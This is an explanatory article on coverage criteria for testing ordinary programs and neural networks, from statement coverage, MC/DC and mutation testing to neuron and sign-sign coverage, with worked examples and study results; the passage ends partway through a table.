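# Is there a single best coverage criterion for testing deep learning systems?

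## What coverage means for programs and for neural networks

A coverage criterion specifies what a set of tests must exercise. For ordinary software, that might be every line of code, or both outcomes of every "if". Deep learning systems contain neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from written instructions. Since 2017, researchers have proposed dozens of coverage criteria for these networks, mostly by analogy with the criteria for code. It is hard to ask whether one of them is best without first knowing what coverage measures in a program.

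### Tests, faults and when to stop

A test is an input on which testers run a program, and a test suite is a set of tests. Testers compare the program's output with the expected result, which they take from the specification, a description of what the program should do. If the two differ, the run is a failure and the program contains a fault, which is a defect in the code, such as an "and" where the programmer should have typed "or". A fault can remain in a program for years without causing a failure if nobody runs an input that triggers it.

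Testing every input would show whether a program is correct, but a program that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. So testers pick a few, and passing those tests proves nothing about the rest. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made this complaint in 1972, and a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, starts from it. In the mid-1970s John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart asked what a test suite must exercise so that a program which passes it contains no errors. Other researchers soon showed that no computable rule can give that guarantee. The criteria used since then are approximations, only loosely linked to correctness. Zhu and colleagues concede that the exact relation between meeting a criterion and having reliable software "remains unclear".

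A criterion still does two useful jobs. It can serve as a stopping rule, which returns only "enough" or "not enough", or as a measurement, which gives a suite a number from 0 to 1. Any measurement becomes a stopping rule once someone picks a threshold, say 0.9. (Plenty of projects stop when the money runs out, criterion or no criterion.)

### Five criteria on one small program

Take a program that works out a bus fare. The three inputs are yes-or-no facts about the passenger.

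```
fare = 10
if child or student:
    fare = 5
if luggage:
    fare = fare + 2
return fare
```

The expressions after the two "if"s are decisions. The yes-or-no items inside them (child, student, luggage) are conditions, and the two ways onward from each decision are branches. A criterion turns the program into a list of test obligations, each of which at least one test has to meet. Coverage is then a simple fraction:

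coverage = obligations that the suite meets ÷ all obligations

Statement coverage has one obligation per statement, which makes six here if each "if" counts as a statement. Branch coverage has one obligation per branch, which makes four. Condition coverage requires each condition to be true in some test and false in some test, which makes six obligations.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) goes further by requiring tests to show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision on its own. For "child or student", a child and an adult, neither of them a student, show this for the condition "child", because only that condition differs between them and the decision changes. The full definition also includes the requirements of branch and condition coverage. The independence requirement is what distinguishes MC/DC, and it adds three obligations here, one per condition. Path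 coverage requires tests to follow every route from the first line to the last. Two decisions with two outcomes each make four routes.

The table shows a test suite as it grows from one test to three. "Adult" means a passenger who is neither a child nor a student. We assume the program evaluates both conditions of the first decision every time.

| Criterion | Obligations | Child with luggage | + student without luggage | + adult without luggage |
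|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Branch | 4 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Condition | 6 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| MC/DC (independence) | 3 | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Path | 4 | 25% | 50% | 75% |

One passenger is enough for full statement coverage. Two passengers give full condition coverage, even though the first decision is true for both and so neither pays the adult fare. The missing path is an adult with luggage.

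These differences matter when the program has a fault. Suppose the programmer typed "child and student" in the first decision. Two tests, a child who is a student with luggage and an adult who is not a student and has no luggage, give this faulty program full statement, branch and condition coverage. It correctly returns 7 and 10. MC/DC also requires a test with a child who is not a student, which reveals the fault because the program charges 10 instead of 5. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) make the same point in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, written for the aviation industry. Their example is that a test with both conditions true and another with both false cannot distinguish "A or B" from "A and B", or from "A" alone.

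One remedy is to try every combination of conditions, but for a decision with *n* conditions that can take 2ⁿ tests, whereas MC/DC generally needs at least *n* + 1. The difference matters in aviation because some logical expressions are long. In the tutorial's figures for software from five airborne systems, most had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. At 100 tests a second, trying every combination of 36 independent inputs would take about 22 years. Path coverage can also require impractically many tests, since ten "if"s in a row can make 1,024 paths and a program with loops can have infinitely many.

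Some obligations are infeasible, meaning that no test can meet them. If the program included the lines "if fare > 20: fare = 20", no test could execute "fare = 20", because the highest possible fare is 12. Coverage would then stay below 100% however good the tests were. Testers would like to exclude such obligations, but no procedure can decide for every program which statements are unreachable.

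None of the five criteria checks whether a program's output is right or whether code is missing. Coverage records only what a test exercised, so a suite can reach 100% on a program that gets every fare wrong. Testers must compare the outputs with expected results separately. The criteria also derive what must be covered from the code itself, so they cannot measure code that was never written. If pensioners should also pay half and the programmer forgot them, there is no branch for pensioners to cover. Hayhurst and colleagues therefore treat code coverage as a check on tests that engineers have already derived from the requirements. Regulators consider that check important, and the aviation guidance DO-178B sets MC/DC as an objective for software at its strictest safety level.

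### Why code coverage says little about a network

A neural network is a long calculation built from small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant) and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. The result is the neuron's activation. A common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron has weights 2 and −3 and no constant. With inputs 1 and 0.5, the sum is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the activation is 0.5. With inputs 1 and 1, the sum is −1, so the activation is 0.

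Neurons are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the raw data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each later layer works on the outputs of the one before, and the output layer gives the result. Most of the testing literature deals with classification, in which the network assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" and "dog". The output layer has one number per class, and the class with the largest number is the network's answer.

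A training program sets the weights automatically. It runs the network on a large collection of examples with known answers, called the training data, and adjusts the weights step by step so that the outputs fit the answers better. The developers choose the data and the number and size of the layers, but they do not choose the rules that the network ends up with and mostly do not know them.

The code that runs a trained network can be as short as this:

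```
values = input
for each layer:
    values = activation(weights of the layer × values)
return the class with the largest value
```

A simple program that runs a neural network loops over the layers and contains no "if" statement. The loop runs once per layer whatever the input, so a single input covers every statement and, if the activation function counts as one operation, the only path. The same lines run whether the weights are random or belong to a network that reads handwritten digits or one that flags malicious files. According to *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018), a programmer writes a program's logic into its control flow, while a network's logic lies in its activation functions and its weights, which the training data determine.

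A fault also means something different in a neural network. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, defines an inference error as a deviation of the output from the expected result for a given input. This matches a failure in a program, but the cause may be mislabelled or missing training examples, in which case there is no faulty line of code to repair. The expected result is also harder to obtain, since for most photographs it doesn't exist until a person labels them.

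### Neurons in the place of statements

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced neuron coverage, the first coverage criterion made for neural networks, and showed that code coverage reveals little about how thoroughly a network has been tested. Pei, Cao and colleagues ran ten randomly picked test inputs through each of fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets. They measured code coverage as the share of lines executed in the Python code for training and testing the networks, and neuron coverage as the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input.

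| Task | Neurons per network | Code coverage | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 52 to 268 | 100% | 25.7% to 33.1% |
| Photographs of objects | 14,888 to 94,059 | 100% | 0.3% to 1.5% |
| Steering a car from road images | 844 to 1,560 | 100% | 2.5% to 3.9% |
| Malicious PDF files | 402 to 802 | 100% | 17.3% to 19.8% |
| Malicious Android apps | 102 to 402 | 100% | 10% to 28.6% |

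Code coverage reached 100% for all fifteen networks, and for most of them a single input was enough. Code coverage therefore cannot be used to distinguish a careful test suite from a careless one for these networks.

Pei and colleagues concluded that neuron coverage measures the thoroughness of tests for neural networks much better than code coverage does, but numbers alone cannot establish this.

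*[Correction: the sentence above contains a drafting slip. It should end "and the numbers in the table alone cannot carry that."]*

The share of all possible pixel colours that occur in ten photographs would also be far below 100%, and nobody would treat it as a measure of thoroughness. The low figures are also partly due to a strict threshold of 0.75. Where layers differed in their range of outputs, the experimenters first rescaled each layer to run from 0 to 1, so a neuron counted only if its output was in the top quarter of its layer's range. Even all 10,000 digit images left between 16% and 42% of the neurons uncovered, while the complete set of PDF files covered them all.

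Better support comes from a smaller experiment on a digit-classification network with 268 neurons. Pei and colleagues compared 100 pairs of images showing the same digit with 100 pairs showing different digits. Each image activated about 84 neurons. On average, same-digit pairs shared 74.2 active neurons and different-digit pairs shared 45.9. This suggests that which neurons are active is related to what the network is classifying, but it is far from showing that each neuron corresponds to one rule.

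The argument for the criterion compares neurons to program statements, because each transforms the output of earlier ones and passes the result to later ones. If a program misbehaves on only one input out of billions, random tests will almost surely miss it, but low coverage shows the tester that some code never ran. Similarly, a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars might have one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. A clown's red nose activates both, and the network classifies the clown as a car. Ordinary test photographs would hardly ever include such a picture.

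The example is a good one, but it sits awkwardly with the criterion. The trouble arises from two neurons being active together, and neuron coverage ticks them off one at a time: an ordinary face and a red car would cover both, with no clown in sight. (As Pei and colleagues themselves note, one cannot always match a neuron to a particular feature anyway.)

Another difference is that an input either runs a statement or does not, whereas the network's code computes every neuron in the layers above for every input, and only the size of the output varies. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that networks have no explicit branches, and use a neuron's influence instead. The lower a neuron's output, the less it affects later neurons, and at zero it has no effect. Because influence varies by degree, someone has to decide how high the output must be for a neuron to count as exercised.

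ReLU contains something like an "if", since it treats positive and negative sums differently. But training, not a programmer, sets the point at which a neuron switches, and the switch need not correspond to any choice that a person would recognise. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, illustrate ordinary control flow with a program that returns the larger of two numbers. It has one path for when *x* is larger and another for when *y* is. Each path has a meaning, so a tester who has covered only one knows which case is untried. Xie and colleagues object that it is unclear whether activating one more neuron brings out any new behaviour.

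A branch is a discrete unit that a programmer wrote to express a choice. Many things in a neural network can be counted, but none has both properties. Researchers have tried single neurons, pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers, intervals of a neuron's output, and chains of neurons that an explanation method rates as important for a prediction. Others ignore the network's internals and divide up the space of possible inputs. Each choice produces a different list of items to cover, and so a different definition of thorough testing for the same network.

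## What it would take for one criterion to be best

A coverage criterion could be the best in three ways. It could be the strictest, so that any test suite that satisfies it also satisfies every other criterion. Test suites that satisfy it could find more faults than those that satisfy the others, for the same number of tests or the same testing effort. Or it could have formal properties that the others lack, such as a coverage score that never falls when a tester adds a test. Researchers have compared criteria for ordinary programs in all these ways since the 1980s, and their results show how much testers can reasonably expect of a criterion for neural networks.

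### Ranking criteria by strictness

Criterion A subsumes criterion B if every test suite that fully satisfies A also fully satisfies B. Branch coverage subsumes statement coverage, because a suite that takes both ways out of every decision also runs every statement. Statement coverage does not subsume branch coverage, because in the bus-fare program a single test, for a child with luggage, ran every statement but took only two of the four branches.

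Some pairs of criteria have no order. As the bus fares showed, a suite can satisfy condition coverage without satisfying branch coverage: for the decision "if (a or b)", one test with only a true and another with only b true cover both conditions but never take the false branch. Now make both a and b false in the second test. The tests take both branches, but b is never true, so branch coverage does not subsume condition coverage either. The two criteria are incomparable. (As before, the program evaluates both conditions every time.)

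In *An Applicable Family of Data Flow Testing Criteria*, Frankl and Weyuker (1988) give a longer ranking, which Rapps and Weyuker had first proved for a very simple programming language. It includes criteria based on data flow, which is how a value travels from the line that assigns it to the lines that use it. The idea is that testers should not trust an assignment if no test has made the program use the assigned value.

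All-uses coverage has one obligation for each pair of an assignment and a use that the assigned value can reach. In the bus-fare program, the variable "fare" has three assignments (10, 5 and "fare + 2") and two uses (the addition and the return). That makes five pairs, since the result of the addition can only reach the return. All-du-paths coverage is stricter, because it requires tests to follow every route from assignment to use that does not repeat a loop, where all-uses requires only one route. With some intermediate criteria left out, the ranking is as follows, and each criterion subsumes everything to its right:

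path → all-du-paths → all-uses → branch → statement

The ranking leaves out criteria that examine the conditions inside a decision, so path coverage may not be best even though it appears to be here. Two test suites for the bus-fare program show why the omission matters.

| Test suite | Branch | Condition | MC/DC (independence) | All-uses (for "fare") | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child with luggage, student without, adult without | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 75% |
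| Child with and without luggage, adult with and without | 100% | 83% | 67% | 100% | 100% |

The suite in the top row satisfies MC/DC, but no adult carries luggage, so no test reaches the addition with the full fare of 10. The suite in the bottom row follows every path but includes no students, so it does not satisfy MC/DC. MC/DC is therefore incomparable with path coverage and with all-uses coverage, and no criterion in the table subsumes all the others.

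Mutation testing has a better claim to being the best criterion. A mutation tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. A suite kills a mutant if at least one test gives a different result on the mutant than on the original. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills, leaving out equivalent mutants, which behave like the original on every input. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work showed that mutation testing subsumes the traditional structural criteria. It subsumes statement coverage, for example, if the tool makes a mutant for each statement that crashes when that statement runs, because only a test that runs the statement can kill that mutant. Subsumption depends on which mutants the tool makes,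 however, and a tool that only changed constants would produce none for many lines.

Strictness alone does not make a criterion best. A criterion that required testing every possible input would be stricter than one that required only some of them, but it would be impossible to satisfy for almost any real program.

### How infeasible obligations disturb the ranking

Path coverage is usually impossible to achieve too, because a program with loops can have infinitely many paths and some paths can never run. Frankl and Weyuker give the example of a loop that always runs five times. Path coverage also requires paths with four passes, six passes and so on, so even testing every possible input would not achieve it.

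Data-flow criteria require only finitely many tests, but they can also include infeasible obligations. When Frankl and Weyuker used their testing tool, they found many programs for which no suite could satisfy a given data-flow criterion. They therefore redefined each criterion to count only feasible obligations. Every program then has a suite that satisfies the criterion, but no general procedure can decide whether a particular suite does. Under the original definitions, it was undecidable whether such a suite existed.

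The redefinition also changes the ranking, because all-du-paths coverage, which was near the top, no longer subsumes even statement coverage. Suppose a program reads two numbers, prints "hello" in a loop that always runs twice, and then chooses between two statements depending on whether the second number is negative. All-du-paths coverage requires only paths that do not repeat a loop. Every run repeats the loop between reading the numbers and using them, so the required paths between those two points are infeasible, and the redefined criterion drops them. A single test with a negative second number then satisfies the criterion, although the statement for non-negative numbers never runs.

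When only feasible paths count, all-uses coverage also no longer ranks above branch coverage, though only for programs that can reach a decision before assigning a value to a variable the decision uses. Frankl and Weyuker found this discouraging because they had hoped that data-flow criteria would fill the gap between branch and path coverage. Path coverage still ranks highest, but a program can have far too many feasible paths to test.

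### Why a stricter criterion can miss more faults

Subsumption compares lists of obligations, but a suite can meet every obligation on a list and still miss a fault. Suppose the bus-fare program contains "fare = 12" where it should have "fare = fare + 2". An adult with luggage still pays the right fare, 12, but a child with luggage pays 12 instead of 7.

The smallest suite that satisfies statement coverage has one test, a passenger who travels at half fare and carries luggage, because any other passenger would leave a statement unexecuted. This test always reveals the fault. The smallest suite for branch coverage has two tests, one passenger at half fare and one adult, and exactly one of them has luggage. If the adult has the luggage, the program correctly returns 5 and 12, and the tests miss the fault. A tester who picks one of these smallest suites at random finds the fault every time with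 statement coverage and half the time with branch coverage, even though branch coverage is stricter and needs twice as many tests.

Frankl and Weyuker (1993), in *A formal analysis of the fault-detecting ability of testing methods*, compared pairs of criteria on several probabilistic measures of fault detection. They proved that a criterion that subsumes another does not always do better on these measures.

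Subsumption does give a guarantee if testers use the criterion only to decide when to stop. Suppose a tester runs a fixed sequence of tests that was written without any criterion in mind. The tester can't reach branch coverage before statement coverage, so a suite that stops at branch coverage includes every test in the one that stops at statement coverage, and reveals at least as many faults. But any improvement comes from the extra tests, so the guarantee leaves open whether a stricter criterion is better when both suites are the same size.

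### What experiments on fault detection found

Early experiments tended to favour the stricter criteria. According to the summary by Hamidi and colleagues, studies that used real faults generally found all-uses coverage better than branch coverage, and mutation testing better still. However, the programs were small (the largest in some of the earliest experiments had 78 lines), and no study compared all three criteria under the same conditions.

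Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, worked on a much larger scale. They used five open-source Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines of code. For each program, they randomly drew 1,000 suites of each size from the developers' own tests, with sizes of 3, 10, 30, 100 and so on, up to 3,000 where the program had enough tests. This gave 31,000 suites in total. For each suite they measured statement coverage, branch coverage and what they call modified condition coverage, which by their definition needs 2ⁿ tests for a decision with *n* conditions and so is stricter than MC/DC. They measured effectiveness as the share of mutants the suite killed.

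Inozemtseva and Holmes used Kendall's τ to compare coverage with effectiveness. It is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. When they ignored suite size, τ was between 0.79 and 0.95. It was always lower among suites of the same size. It fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for the document library Apache POI, depending on the size of the suites and the type of coverage, and from at least 0.80 to almost zero for Joda Time, a library for dates and times. They concluded that much of the apparent link exists because larger suites cover more code and kill more mutants.

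They also used a second measure of effectiveness, the number of mutants a suite kills divided by the number of mutants on lines it runs. Correlations at a fixed suite size were generally low on this measure. This is not very surprising, because a suite cannot kill a mutant on a line it never runs, and the division removes that obvious benefit of running more lines.

The more important finding for choosing a best criterion is that the type of coverage hardly mattered. The suites ranked almost identically under all three types, with τ between 0.91 and 0.92 for each pair of types. A developer who measured only statement coverage would have learned about as much as one who measured the strictest type.

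The result has limits. Some earlier studies had seen a benefit only at very high coverage, which the random suites seldom reached. Inozemtseva and Holmes also assumed that any mutant a program's full suite failed to kill was equivalent, which removed up to 35% of a program's mutants. They counted mutants rather than faults that programmers had made.

### The dispute over suite size

Gopinath and colleagues reached a different conclusion at the same conference. In *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), they note that developers seldom compare many suites for one program and usually want to know whether the suite they have is any good. The study therefore compared suites across 250 Java projects. Statement coverage, the weakest of the three criteria, predicted the share of mutants killed better than branch or path coverage did. Adding suite size to a model that already included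 coverage did not improve its predictions. *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage* (2015), a mutation researcher's reply to Inozemtseva and Holmes, likewise treats the strong correlation in their raw figures as their main result.

Gopinath and Holmes later tried to settle the matter together in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). They and their co-authors argue that comparing random suites of a fixed size is misleading, because developers do not set out to write a fixed number of tests. Developers write tests to exercise a new feature, expose a fault or raise coverage, and the suite grows as a result. If aiming for coverage leads a developer to write more tests, and those tests find more faults, then the larger suite is part of how coverage improves fault detection. Holding size constant removes that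 part of the effect and reduces the variation in coverage, so the remaining correlation is bound to be weaker.

Their statistical objection concerns studies that correlate a score with the detection of a single real fault, which a suite either detects or misses. In one example, 23 of 6,068 tests reveal the fault, so a random suite with 10% of the tests detects it with a probability of 0.91. Since nearly every suite succeeds, the outcome varies little, and even a perfect relationship could produce a correlation of only 0.56, which is moderate by the usual rules of thumb. This objection has little force against Inozemtseva and Holmes, because they measured effectiveness as the share of many mutants a suite detected, not as a yes or no.

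Chen and colleagues proposed another way to account for suite size. For each of 231 real faults in Java programs, they went through the developers' tests in random order and kept each test that covered something new. They did the same with mutants, keeping each test that killed a new one, and repeated both procedures 100 times per fault. Then they compared the results at equal suite sizes, with purely random suites as a baseline.

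Until coverage was complete, suites chosen by coverage detected on average at least as many faults as suites chosen by mutation. Both did better than random selection. Once coverage was complete, it could no longer guide the choice of tests, but mutation still set requirements for further tests to meet. Using coverage first and switching to mutation at that point gave the best results at every suite size. So even between two criteria, the better one depended on how many tests the developer had already chosen.

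Chen and colleagues themselves point out a weakness in the comparison. The number of tests is a poor measure of how much work testing takes, because one test may run a few instructions and another millions, and a developer can merge several tests into one without changing what they check. The researchers recommend measuring running time, or giving each criterion the same budget for generating tests.

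In a newer experiment, no criterion was consistently best either. Hamidi and colleagues collected 6,066 faulty Python programs that five language models had written for four sets of programming tasks, keeping only faults that fewer than a quarter of the available tests revealed. For each program, they built 100 suites per criterion from tests that a language model had generated. A suite triggers a fault if the faulty program's output differs from the correct program's on at least one test. On average, suites built for branch coverage triggered 38.9% of the faults, those for statement coverage 32.9% and those for mutation 32.2%. The paper's abstract puts mutation slightly ahead, which does not match these averages. Branch coverage suites triggered the most faults for all five models on one set of short programming exercises, but mutation suites did so for three of the five on a set that makes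 heavy use of software libraries.

All three criteria were only slightly better than random selection, given the effort of running more tests. The suites also *detected* only about 1% to 2% of the faults, because the expected outputs in the generated tests were mostly wrong. The choice of criterion mattered far less here than the quality of the expected outputs.

### Properties that any criterion should have

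Instead of comparing criteria with each other, one can ask what any reasonable criterion must satisfy. Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, stated such requirements as axioms, where an "adequate" suite is one that satisfies the criterion. Four of them are:

- **Applicability:** every program has an adequate suite.
- **Non-exhaustive applicability:** at least one program has an adequate suite that does not contain every possible input.
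- **Monotonicity:** adding tests to an adequate suite leaves it adequate.
- **No credit for no testing:** a suite without tests is never adequate.

The requirement that at least one program be testable without trying every input rules out exhaustive testing, the strictest criterion. Applicability rules out ordinary branch coverage, because some programs contain branches that no input can reach. Weyuker explains that, in practice, a tester who has covered 80% of the branches cannot tell whether to look for more tests or stop because the other 20% are unreachable. Only two of the five existing criteria she examined satisfied all her axioms. She later added more axioms in *The evaluation of program-based software test data adequacy criteria* to exclude unsuitable criteria that satisfied the original ones.

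Weyuker kept correct outputs out of the definition of adequacy because, if a monotonic criterion also required the program to pass every test in the suite, no program with a fault could have an adequate suite. Suppose a suite were adequate for a program that gives a wrong output on an input *t*. By monotonicity, the suite would still be adequate after someone added *t*. But the program fails on *t*, so the larger suite cannot be adequate. Finding an adequate suite would therefore amount to proving the program correct.

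Her axioms treat a criterion as a yes-or-no rule. For criteria that give a score, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) name three essential properties in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. The score must be monotonic, meaning that adding tests never lowers it. It must be order-independent, meaning that running the same tests in a different order does not change it. It must also have a known upper bound, so that testers can tell when to stop. They connect these properties to Ammann and Offutt's textbook definition of a coverage criterion as a rule, or set of rules, that imposes test requirements on a set of tests.

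Any criterion that measures the share of a fixed, finite list of obligations that a test suite meets has all three properties. Adding a test never reduces the number of obligations met, the order of the tests doesn't affect which obligations they meet, and the share cannot exceed 1. Scores that do not count obligations can lack all three properties, and Kim and colleagues argue that this is true of NeuraL Coverage, a criterion for neural networks.

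A criterion can be ruled out for lacking these properties, but having them does not show that it is the best. For example, a rule that required tests to run every second line of a program would be monotonic, order-independent and bounded, but nobody would recommend it.

### How aviation rules choose

Aviation software shows how people choose a coverage criterion when they have to commit to one. DO-178C, the guidance that replaced DO-178B in 2011, assigns software to a level according to the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. The level determines which structural coverage developers must achieve.

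| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Required structural coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | Statement |
| D | Minor | None |
| E | No safety effect | None |

Decision coverage here is essentially branch coverage. Each criterion in the table subsumes those at the levels below, so the criteria have a clear ranking by strictness, and the rules use it. But they require the strictest criterion only where a failure could be catastrophic. For less critical software, they require only weaker evidence, which costs less to produce.

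Inozemtseva and Holmes object that the MC/DC requirement may raise costs without improving quality. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because aviation developers must cover all feasible obligations and few of the random Java suites came close to that. But ranking criteria by strictness does not show that MC/DC finds enough additional faults to justify its cost.

Ordinary software therefore has no single best criterion. Neither MC/DC nor path coverage subsumes the other, and in experiments the leading criterion changed with the programs, the faults and the number of tests. Developers choose according to how serious a failure would be and how much testing is practical. Google, for example, uses an approach similar to the combination of coverage and mutation that did best in an experiment by Chen and colleagues, but Chen and colleagues say Google chose it for practicality and efficiency.

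## Network counterparts of statement coverage and MC/DC

Researchers modelled the early criteria for neural networks on statement coverage and MC/DC, the least and most demanding criteria on the aviation scale. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) describe neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage and examine a family of criteria derived from MC/DC. MC/DC subsumes statement coverage for every program, but the ranking of the network criteria depends on thresholds, training data and other settings that the tester chooses.

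A very small network is enough to compare the criteria. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons (neurons between the input and the output) and one output:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y  = h1 − h2
class A if y is positive, otherwise class B
```

The neuron h1 gives the amount by which x1 exceeds x2, and h2 gives the amount by which x2 exceeds x1. At most one can be positive at a time. The output y equals x1 − x2, so the network answers A exactly when x1 is larger.

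### Criteria that count activations

Neuron coverage has one obligation per neuron, so there are two here, one for each hidden neuron. With a threshold of 0.5, the test (1, 0) covers h1 and the test (0, 1) covers h2, so these two tests reach 100% coverage.

Ma and colleagues wanted a finer measure. They run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest output of every neuron. Outputs within that range belong to what they call the neuron's major function region, and outputs beyond it to the corner-case region. Their *k*-multisection neuron coverage divides each neuron's range into *k* equal sections and requires tests to reach all of them:

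coverage = sections reached ÷ (*k* × number of neurons)

Suppose both hidden neurons ranged from 0 to 4 in training and *k* is 4, so there are eight obligations, one for each section. (A value on the border between two sections counts towards the upper one.) The two tests that satisfied neuron coverage reach only half of the sections. Full coverage takes at least six tests, because six sections require a positive output and only one neuron can be positive in any test. These six are enough: (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3).

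Neuron boundary coverage covers corner cases with two obligations per neuron, an output above the training maximum and an output below the training minimum. Strong neuron activation coverage keeps only the first. On the small network, the tests (5, 0) and (0, 5) satisfy strong neuron activation coverage. Boundary coverage cannot exceed 50% there because half of its obligations are infeasible. Both training minimums are 0, and ReLU never gives a negative output.

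The same thing seems to happen in larger networks. Usman and colleagues measured 1.16% strong-activation coverage and 0.58% boundary coverage on LeNet-5, a network that reads handwritten digits. The second figure is exactly half the first, as it would be if no test image took any neuron below its training minimum.

Top-*k* neuron coverage instead compares each neuron with the others in its layer. A neuron counts as covered if its output is among the *k* highest in the layer on at least one test. With *k* = 1, the tests (1, 0) and (0, 1) again give 100%. Ma and colleagues also count top-*k* neuron patterns, which are the different combinations of top neurons that a test suite produces across all layers. This count has no target value, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop. It can also be little more than a count of the tests. For example, 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 patterns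 on each of two large image classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-50.

The scores depend heavily on the settings. With *k* = 10,000, the photographs gave section coverage of 13.5% on VGG-19 and 22.8% on ResNet-50, and with *k* = 1,000 they gave 32.2% and 43.0%. With *k* = 10,000, a set of 5,000 photographs cannot score above 50%, because each photograph reaches at most one section per neuron. Boundary coverage is just as sensitive. On the digit network LeNet-4, it fell from 9.1% to 0.3% when Ma and colleagues moved each bound outwards by one standard deviation of the neuron's output.

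### A fault that the activations cannot show

Suppose the correct output for the small network is A when x1 is larger than x2, except that it is B whenever x1 + x2 exceeds 10. The network has not learned the exception, so it outputs A for (8, 5), although the sum is 13 and the correct output is B.

On the input (8, 5), h1 is 3 and h2 is 0. The input (3, 0) produces the same activations, but A is correct on it. Any criterion that depends only on these activations must treat the two tests as identical. If a suite already contains (3, 0), adding (8, 5) cannot raise its coverage, however many sections the tester chooses. The six tests that reached every section all have sums of 3 or less, so they miss the fault despite achieving 100% coverage.

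The network lacks the rule, just as the bus-fare program lacked one for pensioners, so it has no internal part corresponding to that rule for tests to cover. A criterion defined on the inputs could distinguish (8, 5) from (3, 0).

A network with thousands of neurons will rarely give two different inputs exactly the same activations, so the example doesn't show how often such faults occur. But classifiers are supposed to discard information. A digit classifier should respond in much the same way to every 7, and it is at fault if it also responds that way to an image that is not a 7.

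### MC/DC for pairs of neurons

Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), object that counting single neurons ignores how one layer affects the next. They treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Each obligation concerns one condition neuron and one decision neuron, and meeting it takes two tests, as in MC/DC. (Their definitions also allow groups of neurons in place of single ones.)

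A condition in a program is either true or false, so it is obvious when it has changed. For neurons, Sun and colleagues define two kinds of change. A neuron's sign is +1 if the activation function leaves its sum unchanged and −1 otherwise. With ReLU, positive sums therefore have the sign +1, negative sums have −1, and a sum of exactly zero counts as +1. A value change is any difference that the tester considers significant, such as a doubling. The tester specifies it in a "value function". Combining the two kinds of change gives four criteria:

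| Criterion | Condition neuron | Decision neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | Sign changes | Sign changes |
| Value-sign | Value changes, sign stays | Sign changes |
| Sign-value | Sign changes | Value changes, sign stays |
| Value-value | Value changes, sign stays | Value changes, sign stays |

In all four criteria, every other neuron in the condition neuron's layer must keep its sign. Sign-sign coverage is the closest to MC/DC. Sun and colleagues added the other three because a decision neuron can change sign when no condition neuron does, and its value can change a lot without changing sign. They had in mind adversarial examples, pairs of inputs that look almost the same but receive different answers.

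On the small network, sign-sign coverage has two obligations, one for h1 and y and one for h2 and y. The sums inside h1 and h2 are exact opposites. If x1 is larger, h1 has the sign +1 and h2 has −1, and if x2 is larger, the signs are reversed. Switching between these cases changes both signs, which the criterion forbids.

The remaining case is a tie, as on the input (1, 1), where both sums are zero and both signs are therefore +1. Changing the input to (0, 1) changes the sign of h1 but not h2, and y goes from 0 to −1. If zero also counts as positive for y, these two tests meet the obligation for h1. No two tests can meet the one for h2, so the maximum is 50%, and a suite without an exact tie scores zero. Strictly, the definition does not cover y, because it compares values before and after the activation function, and output neurons have no activation function. Counting zero as negative for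 y would make h2's obligation feasible and h1's infeasible, so the maximum would still be 50%.

These tests meet the obligation even though h1 outputs 0 on both of them. The change in y comes entirely from h2, whose output rises from 0 to 1 while its sign stays the same.

The worked example in the paper by Sun and colleagues has the same problem. The condition neuron's sum falls from 0.4 to −1 and the decision neuron's falls from 0.8 to −14, and the paper presents the first change as independently affecting the second. But another neuron in the condition's layer rises from 0 to 2, and its weight of −7 produces the entire −14. This rise is not a sign change, because zero counts as positive. If only the condition neuron had switched off, the decision neuron's sum would have been 0 and its sign would not have changed.

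MC/DC isolates the effect of one condition in a program by holding the others constant. Sign-sign coverage follows the same form but holds only the signs of the other neurons constant. Their values can still change by any amount within those signs, so the comparison does not establish the independence that MC/DC was designed to demonstrate.

The table gives the highest coverage any suite can reach on the small network. A difference of at least 1 counts as a value change.

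| Criterion | Obligations | Highest coverage | Tests that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron (threshold 0.5) | 2 | 100% | (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| Top-1 | 2 | 100% | (1, 0), (0, 1) |
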